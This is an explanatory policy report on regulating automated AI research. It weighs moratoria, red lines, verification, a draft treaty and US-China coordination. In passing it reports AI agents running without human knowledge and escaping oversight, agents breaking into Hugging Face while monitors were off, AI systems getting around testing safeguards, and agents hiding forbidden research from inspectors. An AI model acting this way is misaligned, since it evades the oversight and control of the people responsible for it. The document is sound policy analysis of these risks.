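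Twenty of the 25 participants placed automated AI research among the gravest and most pressing dangers that AI poses. Their most common reason (18 interviews) was that it would amplify other dangers. In 17 interviews, researchers worried that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Only two researchers clearly dismissed the possibility of recursive self-improvement, although 16 interviews included technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Academics were generally more sceptical than researchers at frontier companies.

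Despite this concern, the researchers were split on whether red lines were a good idea, though almost all favoured measures to increase transparency. One forecasting researcher objected that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk of an intelligence explosion.

A law might forbid AI agents from launching any training run above 10^24 operations without a named person's approval. Officials could check compliance against a data centre's records. But an agent could run 100 experiments of 10^22 operations each, use the same total compute, and discover an algorithm that mattered more than any single large run. If the law counted total compute, it might stop thousands of trivial experiments. A vaguer rule against "dangerous self-improvement" would cover the right cases in principle, but companies and regulators would argue about every case.

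Other objections concerned enforcement and timing. One frontier researcher called checking compliance "a nightmare". Another participant worried that a red line set early could block beneficial work and one set late would be useless. But a former frontier researcher described red lines as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", which is also an argument in their favour, because a crude rule that leaves little to judgement can be hard to manipulate.

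The counts do not represent AI researchers as a whole. Only 14% of those invited took part, and Field and colleagues recruited seven participants through papers on related subjects and ten through recommendations or professional contacts. The first author alone developed the categories for the analysis, and Claude sorted some of the answers. The interviews also took place before the rapid growth of automation in 2026. One participant thought AI research might become automated and turn out to be "not that big of a deal", which others might now find easier or harder to believe.

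### The case for a moratorium

The argument for a ban depends mainly on the possibility of permanent harm, such as AI taking control away from people irreversibly. A moratorium that turns out to be unnecessary does less lasting damage, because a government can lift it and most of the benefits of AI will still arrive later.

A simple calculation shows how small a reduction in risk could justify a delay. Suppose a one-year moratorium delayed medical advances that would have saved 6 million lives. Counting only the roughly 8 billion people alive today, the moratorium would save more lives than it cost if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than

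6 million / 8 billion = 0.075 percentage points

People who put the risk at several per cent could easily believe that a year of safety research would reduce it by that much. The case for a ban is weaker if the research achieves little, and it becomes a case against one if the ban increases the risk by moving the work to less careful developers. Even people who agree that the danger is real therefore often disagree about what a ban would accomplish.

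Weak oversight is a second reason to stop. Companies cannot yet reliably tell whether a model has hidden goals, and METR judged that leading companies' agents plausibly had the means and motive to start running without human knowledge. Letting such systems design their successors could pass a fault on to models that are harder to inspect. According to Roll Call, Sanders argued that if AI leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. Casar added that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

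A ban can also be easier to follow than a duty to keep risks acceptable. An engineer who sees an agent launch a forbidden training run knows to report it without estimating the chance of a catastrophe. Officials don't have to negotiate a separate standard with each company, and a company that wants to slow down knows its domestic competitors have to stop too.

A narrow ban would disrupt little current work if legislators passed it soon, since Anthropic said in June that full recursive self-improvement had not yet arrived. Once companies depended on such self-improvement, they would have much more to lose and would lobby harder against a ban. But companies could still gain most of the speed by automating everything just short of the forbidden point, so some supporters want a broader rule.

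### When would a moratorium end?

People who support a ban "until it is safe" still have to decide what evidence would be enough. Khanna's ban would end once there were federal safeguards and an agency gave its approval. The Sanders–Casar pause would end once there was a fully staffed department and clear rules. Brakel's proposed limit would end once the necessary research was complete. None of these conditions includes a specific scientific test.

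The staffing condition could make the length of the pause depend on politics. A president who disliked AI could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, while one who favoured the industry could fill them quickly and issue weak rules. Legislators could reduce this problem by setting deadlines for the department to publish its rules and letting companies challenge unreasonable delays in court.

Drug regulation is a precedent for making companies prove safety first. But a drug, unlike a self-improving system, stays the same after its trials, and regulators can count the patients who recover or suffer side effects. An agency could instead lift the ban in stages. It might first allow agents to run small, isolated experiments, then larger ones after several generations of models had passed tests for sabotage and staff had shown they understood the results. Each stage would provide evidence for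 the next, though a model that behaved well in small experiments might behave differently when it had more power.

### The case against

A moratorium would delay useful work, but the size of the delay depends on how much AI currently contributes. METR's tentative figures suggest that AI has made progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast. If a one-year ban removed all of that assistance and nothing else, the company would lose about

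12 × (1 − 1/1.7) ≈ 5 months

of progress. That cost is modest, but so is the extra time it would give safety researchers. If AI later made research ten times as fast, the same ban would cost almost 11 months of progress in a year. Much of the cost would fall on people who would have benefited from better medicines, and a broad ban would also take away tools that safety researchers use.

Broad wording could cause harm well beyond AI research. The early summary of the Sanders–Casar bill defined superintelligence as AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Today's best models, which already equal experts in much of mathematics and programming, might have met that definition. The later text is narrower because it requires AI to outperform people in most domains or tasks. Precise wording is especially important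 in a law that can send people to prison, because US courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids. Casar has said the bill would not pause all AI systems.

A ban could also make dangerous work harder to see. Anthropic and OpenAI currently publish figures on how much of their research AI carries out. If automated research became a crime, prosecutors could use those figures as evidence, which would give companies a reason to stop collecting them. Companies might also relabel research as product development or move it elsewhere. Secrecy was already a concern among the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed. Seventeen of the 25 expected companies or governments to reserve advanced research systems increasingly for internal use. However, of the 20 who clearly addressed whether companies would release these systems, only ten expected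 companies to keep them internal.

Supporters of Khanna's bill can reply that it would put auditors inside the companies. This would make evasion harder, but the auditors would need enough access to identify forbidden research among thousands of ordinary computing jobs. Some of the interviewed researchers thought enforcing red lines would probably require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. Such measures seem less likely to be needed for a rule limited to a few companies with enormous data centres than for one covering everyone who modifies an open-weight model.

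Amodei considers a full stop "infeasible and undesirable" and wants companies to keep developing AI under limits. His objection applies less to a ban on only full recursive self-improvement, which would still let Anthropic use AI for most of its current research. A ban on any use of AI to improve AI would be much closer to the pause he opposes, because Claude writes most of the company's code.

Some people who take the danger seriously also want less than a ban. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, said Sanders and Casar deserved credit for confronting superintelligence but called for "a more measured approach".

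### Checking companies' promises first

In early 2026, the policy writer Dean Ball proposed an alternative to banning automated research or imposing detailed safety standards. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, Ball argues that the most important fact for policymakers is uncertainty about the effects of automation. Automation might only produce noticeably better models every month or two, or it might lead to superintelligence within months. Ball doubts that officials can yet write standards that improve on companies' own practices, and thinks they might easily make those practices worse.

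Ball would start by having private organisations, under federal oversight, check companies' safety promises and claims and report the results, much as accountants audit financial statements. These organisations could also advise the government on how automated research affects jobs, competition and national security. Ball estimates that auditors' fees average less than 0.1% of a public company's revenue, but AI verification could cost more because the work is less standardised.

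Outside verification would help resolve disputes like one that arose soon after California's SB 53 took effect. Within a day of OpenAI releasing a new coding model, an AI safety group accused the company of breaking the law by not following its own safety policy. The policy was ambiguous, and there was no trusted organisation to settle the argument. Verification could also have helped before the Hugging Face attack, because an outsider might have noticed that OpenAI was not running its monitors on the tests involved.

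A new law might not be necessary, because an insurer could agree to cover an AI company only if it passed verification. Ball discloses a small equity stake in a start-up that works on AI insurance, which is a reason to examine the suggestion carefully but not to dismiss it. Ball also warns that verifiers could become too close to the companies, charge more than new competitors can afford, or let verification become a formality.

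The main weakness of Ball's plan is that a company could keep its promises and still be dangerous. If it promised only to write a report before letting AI train a successor, a verifier could confirm the report existed but not stop the training. The plan therefore suits people who expect to have time to learn which standards work before dangerous self-improvement arrives. Khanna's plan would be safer if there isn't enough time. The two could also be combined, with verifiers providing evidence for when to impose or lift a ban.

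Congress has also started to consider verification. A draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act defines "independent verification organizations", according to a section-by-section summary from Rep. Trahan's office. The draft would also formally establish the Center for AI Standards and Innovation within the Commerce Department.

### A joint committee of Congress

Legislators may struggle to choose among these proposals because AI research affects national security, commerce, energy and employment, which different congressional committees handle. The Center for American Progress proposes a joint select committee, which would be temporary and include members of both the House and the Senate. The think tank considers the danger from automated AI research urgent enough that Congress should act decisively.

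A joint committee could hire technical staff, question AI companies once instead of in separate hearings, and draft one bill for both chambers. It could decide whether "self-improvement" includes filtering data or only training a successor without human involvement, before prosecutors and judges had to.

But a committee cannot create agreement where none exists. In 2011, Congress gave a joint select committee of 12 members about three months to find ways to reduce the federal deficit. Congress guaranteed the committee's plan a quick vote and scheduled automatic spending cuts in case it failed, but the members still could not agree on a plan. A committee on AI would need a similarly short deadline, because companies could release several generations of models during a year of hearings. Congress could also pass a narrow, temporary ban on full recursive self-improvement while the committee worked,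 which would have little effect on companies if they are as far from it as they say.

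## Would national rules hold if rivals carried on?

An act of Congress could slow American AI companies while Chinese ones carried on. According to the race objection, the United States would then lose its lead without making anyone safer, because another country would build equally dangerous systems slightly later.

The objection that foreign rivals would undermine a national rule holds only if the rule slows domestic companies a lot, and foreign companies keep up their pace and catch up before the extra time has produced better safety. Many proposed rules, such as embedded evaluators, incident reports and shutdown drills, hardly slow anyone. They take some money and staff time, so a country can adopt them whatever its rivals do. The objection matters mainly for research compute caps, long waiting periods and bans.

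### When is it rational to join a race?

Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, models the choice as a game between two parties, which could be companies or countries. Each decides whether to start recursive self-improvement. A party that starts gains a benefit of 1. Each project also does expected damage r to both parties, so two projects do damage of 2r to each. One party's payoffs are:

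| | The other party starts | The other party holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **It starts** | 1 − 2r | 1 − r |
| **It holds back** | −r | 0 |

Starting changes a party's payoff by 1 − r whatever the other party does, so a party should start if r is below 1 and hold back if r is above 1.

Suppose r is 3/2. A party that starts alone gets −0.5, but holding back would give it 0. A party's payoff also falls, from −1.5 to −2, if it joins in after the other has started. Both parties therefore hold back, even without a treaty.

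Now suppose r is 1/4. A party that starts alone gets 0.75, and a party whose rival has started raises its own payoff from −0.25 to 0.5 by starting too. Both therefore start, and both end up better off than if neither had. The two cases differ only in how large both parties believe the damage is compared with the benefit.

The familiar race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best choice leaves both worse off. It occurs when r is between 1/2 and 1. With r at 3/4, for example, each party gains 0.25 by starting, whatever the other does, but if both start, each ends up with −0.5. People who think self-improvement could destroy humanity usually put r far above 1, so in this version of the game they cannot use a rival's actions to justify starting.

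A rival that carries on may give a party reason to stop holding back if the risks of separate projects don't add up. For example, self-improvement might either always end in disaster or never do so, in which case a second project would add no danger. Suppose a party gains 1 by starting a project, and the risk lowers each party's payoff by r whether one or both start. If both start, each gets 1 − r, instead of the 1 − 2r it would get if the risks added up. When r is 3/2, a party whose rival has started gets −0.5 by joining and −1.5 by holding back, so it joins. If the rival holds back, the party does better to hold back too. Both starting and both holding back are therefore stable outcomes. Conitzer compares this to two tenants in a house that may be extremely flammable. If one is going to light candles anyway, the other might as well enjoy some too, although both would be much safer in the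 dark.

Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between these extremes. If a second project adds a fraction *a* of the first one's damage, joining a rival changes a party's payoff by 1 − *ar*. When *r* is 3/2, a party gains by joining if *a* is below two thirds.

Fear of falling behind has a similar effect. Conitzer's game includes no special penalty for being the only party without self-improving AI. Suppose a penalty of 1 is added. With r at 3/2 and risks that add up, a party whose rival has started gets −2 by joining and −2.5 by holding back. It therefore joins, though it still would not start first.

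In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would break a treaty even if it were certain the other was keeping it, so the treaty needs penalties. If both sides holding back and both sides racing are each stable outcomes, each side would keep the treaty if it could be sure the other was doing so, and inspections might be enough.

The game also assumes that both parties agree about r. If one government believes r is 1/4 and the other believes it is 3/2, the first will start regardless. Starting is also rarely a single decision, since companies have been automating their research gradually. Conitzer notes that governments could create a clear decision by defining a red line.

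### How much of a lead is there to lose?

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues guessed that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into a US pause. If China paused too, they guessed, the next country might need a couple of years to catch up. Open-weight models also limit any lead, because anyone can use them for research, and in May 2026 they were about four months behind the best closed models.

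A country can spend a lead on safety, but a small one doesn't last long. The AI Futures Project's nine-month rule for research models would roughly halve the pace of progress once AI did all the research. If American companies led by six months and Chinese ones kept their speed, the lead would last

6 / (1 − 0.5) = 12 months

A 60-day waiting period would cause a much shorter delay. Gould and Bostock estimate a 126-day delay to superintelligence, which would use up about four of the six months.

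This calculation treats the rival's pace as independent of the leader's, which is probably wrong. Followers learn from published research and can distil a leading model. Nobody has a reliable figure for how much of Chinese progress depends on the American frontier in this way. If the share were a third, halving the American pace would reduce the Chinese pace by a sixth, and the lead would last 18 months instead of 12. Distillation also makes a lead harder to keep. Under the nine-month rule, foreign companies could often copy from a new model before its developer's own researchers could use it.

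Chip export controls are the main US tool for preserving the lead. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the most advanced AI chip China may buy is Nvidia's second-tier H200, and only under licence. According to the article, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said China had ordered few H200s while building its own chip industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind". Bessent helps run the policy, so his assessment is not neutral.

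Companies can also get around the controls by renting chips in other countries over the internet. In November 2026, the US government issued a rule to stop this (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). The rule restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under US arms embargoes and requires licences for five more countries, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

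If the controls work, they give American companies more room to slow down. But they also give China a reason to make its own chips, and inspectors can track new chips most easily while a few firms make nearly all of them. The controls could therefore protect the American lead for now and make compliance with a later treaty harder to check.

The value of a lead also depends on how fast AI is improving. If progress were ten times as fast, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at today's rate. A leader could then slow down considerably and still be far ahead. But a rival that saw such a gap opening would have much more reason to steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres.

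### What China and the US have said and agreed

China's official statements support human control of AI and some coordination with the US. When President Xi Jinping met President Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi said the two countries should work together against AI safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). In September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the United Nations should be the main channel for global AI governance, and that China was also willing to keep talking to the US (Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026)). These statements do not mention self-improvement or commit China to slowing anything.

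Trump has been less open to international rules. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, he told other Pacific leaders that the US opposed global AI regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. Xinhua's account of the meeting mentions human control only in general terms.

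The two governments have nevertheless talked about AI all year. At a summit in Beijing in May, they agreed to hold new safety talks (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). Former US officials told Chow that such talks could also help Washington learn about China's progress and weaknesses. The Chinese commerce ministry said the first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

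During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two sides agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, 2026). On 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article in the Chinese business publication Caixin, still described the next round as scheduled for that month. It proposed that the two countries discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Such a rule would not cover models that companies use only for their own research.

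Bessent wants the United States and China to be able to warn each other promptly about serious incidents involving their own models, through a channel that journalists have compared to a nuclear hotline. Public statements do not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

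OpenAI did not connect its own agents to the Hugging Face break-in until about a week after the attack ended, so American officials could not have used a hotline to warn anyone during the attack. If the agents had broken into a Chinese company, Beijing might have thought the United States had attacked deliberately, and even a late explanation could have helped. A hotline would work much better if companies had to report loss-of-control incidents to their own governments within hours.

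### The heads of state's call

Other governments have asked for more than a hotline. On 21 September, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission published a joint statement, whose text and signatories appear in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It cites recent cases in which AI systems got around testing safeguards and broke into real systems, and it makes three requests:

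- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents, and countries in every region should have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

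The countries were Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Foreign ministers signed for Bahrain, Türkiye and the Emirates. Others could still join, but neither the US nor China was on the list when Finland published it.

The statement sets no limit on self-improvement, and Brakel demanded one in response. A meeting of states also need not lead to any action. Still, many of the statement's signatories could help enforce a later agreement. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, the only company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines.

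### A draft treaty

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted an agreement that would stop progress worldwide towards artificial superintelligence, possibly for decades. The US and China would lead the agreement through an executive council that could later admit other powers. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections.

The draft would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or four times the limit, and Sacks puts today's leading models at about 1,000 times the limit. People could keep using existing models and developing specialised AI, such as self-driving cars.

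Governments would find existing AI chips through sales records, power use, inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence work, and would track new ones from the factory. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility.

A simple calculation explains why the cap is so low. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second but runs at 40% of that speed, 16 chips need 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach 10^24. But about 320 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP, enough for a banned run, in three months. At roughly $30,000 each, they would cost about $10 million, so inspectors would have to find facilities far smaller than the data centres that companies use to train frontier models.

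The draft would also restrict research into better general-purpose AI and into ways of defeating the inspections. Countries outside the agreement could not buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project by other means.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would give up the US lead, forgo useful AI and impose costs on industry. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify this, and cite surveys in which many experts give roughly that figure. They accept that the political will does not exist, so they propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. Someone who thought the risk was a thousand times lower might reasonably prefer to keep the benefits of better AI.

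The treaty would also need a way to end. Suggested conditions for ending it include a years-long record of solving alignment problems and agreement among experts that the methods work. Such agreement may be hard to reach. Conitzer describes an October 2026 working group that tried to list the conditions under which self-improvement would be acceptable. Its suggestions ranged from fixing software vulnerabilities to deeply understanding how to align more advanced AI, and Conitzer thinks the participants were imagining fundamentally different futures.

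### How each side could check the other

Neither government would stop its own companies on the basis of the other's promise alone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of verification, some relying on features inside the chips, some on devices outside them and some on people. If the layers are independent, a country that defeats one may still be caught by another. The table shows the main methods, along with ordinary inspections.

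| Method | How it works | Readiness and weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Certificates from chips** | A chip keeps a signed record of the work it has done | At an early stage; the owner may be able to tamper with the chip |
| **Network taps** | Devices on the cables record how chips exchange data, which differs between training and answering users | The basic equipment exists, but both sides need versions they can trust |
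| **Rerunning samples** | Inspectors repeat random pieces of a declared job on trusted chips and compare the results | Requires detailed records and says nothing about undeclared chips |
| **Power and other sensors** | Sensors estimate how hard the chips are working | Simple meters exist, but they cannot show what the work is for |
| **Site inspections** | Inspectors count chips and check their connections | Possible now, but intrusive and limited to known sites |
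| **Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence** | People reveal secret projects, or spies find them | Possible now, but a state can threaten its own staff |

Inspectors may need to rerun only a small sample to check a company's records. If the company had falsified 1% of them, 300 random checks would find at least one false record about 95% of the time. To protect commercial secrets, inspectors could run the checks inside a sealed facility that both countries had examined and that released only a pass or a fail.

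Governments could begin with inspections and human sources. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need continuous physical access to chips at first, because remote methods are immature and do not work on chips that nobody has located. They therefore reject plans to monitor only new chips. The absolute number of unmonitored chips matters, even if they are a small share of the world's total.

Inspections would not stop a country that broke the agreement openly. A data centre with 100,000 chips of the speed assumed above could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours, and one of 10^26 in about a month. Other countries would have little time to respond. Destroying the chips would give them years of warning, but would also end most current uses of AI. Scher and colleagues chose to leave the chips running under supervision, partly because they thought a harsher treaty would attract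 less support.

### Why algorithms are harder to check

Inspectors can count the chips in a building, but they cannot easily tell what its staff have discovered. A large training run needs many chips and a lot of electricity for weeks, while a better algorithm may be a few pages of code that someone can carry on a memory card.

Yet better algorithms could defeat the limits on training. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, after four years a model that once took 10^24 FLOP to train would need 81 times less. The 16 chips that anyone may own privately could train it in about 22 days. If AI made algorithmic progress ten times as fast, the same reduction would take about five months. Sudden advances are even harder to plan for. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the necessary compute by a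 factor of 7.2 on its own.

One proposed solution depends on the small number of people who can do this research, estimated at thousands or tens of thousands. Governments could interview these researchers, protect whistleblowers and watch for suspicious career changes. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar technique would suggest somebody had done forbidden research.

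Automated research weakens this plan. With as much compute as OpenAI has, a government could run the equivalent of millions of AI researchers working on algorithms while only a handful of people knew. The AI agents are unlikely to report the work to inspectors. The draft would still allow companies to run existing models, so the chips involved could appear to be doing permitted work. To detect this, inspectors would have to examine what the agents were doing, which would expose far more private and commercial information than counting training operations would.

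In November 2025, Scher and colleagues argued that countries should stop before AI could substantially automate AI research, because governments would otherwise have to control how people ran models as well as how they trained them. By August 2026, AI was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research, so a treaty signed now would probably need some controls on running models from the start.

Partial verification could still be useful. A country that cheated on algorithms would usually want large computers to exploit its discoveries, and would risk being caught when it used them. An agreement that only slowed development for a few years could withstand more cheating than one meant to last decades. But its members would have to keep lowering the compute limits, and faster progress would leave them less time to negotiate each reduction.

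### The danger of concentrated power

A global system for tracking chips and researchers could help an authoritarian government control its people. Officials who can see what every large computer is doing could use that knowledge against critics or commercial rivals. The draft treaty would also give two governments most of the authority over AI everywhere, and countries without frontier companies might see it as a way to keep them behind.

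Scher and colleagues reply that racing concentrates power even more. They expect that if someone built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control it, with little public oversight. Pausing would give countries time to decide who should have such power. They also suggest narrow legal authority, shared control and transparency as protections against abuse. Monitoring equipment that could distinguish training from other work without revealing its content would help too.

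This reply is persuasive if superintelligence is close and its owners could control it. If AI progress is about to level off, the treaty would create a permanent surveillance system to prevent something that was not going to happen. Governments could reduce that danger by making the inspection powers expire unless members renewed them, but each expiry date would give a member that wanted to race an easy chance to leave.

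A race that one country expects to win carries a similar danger. Bessent calls the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, but Chinese leaders cannot be sure how the US would use a decisive advantage, and American leaders would have the same worry if China held it. Each government could therefore want a limit on self-improvement even if it fully trusted its own engineers.
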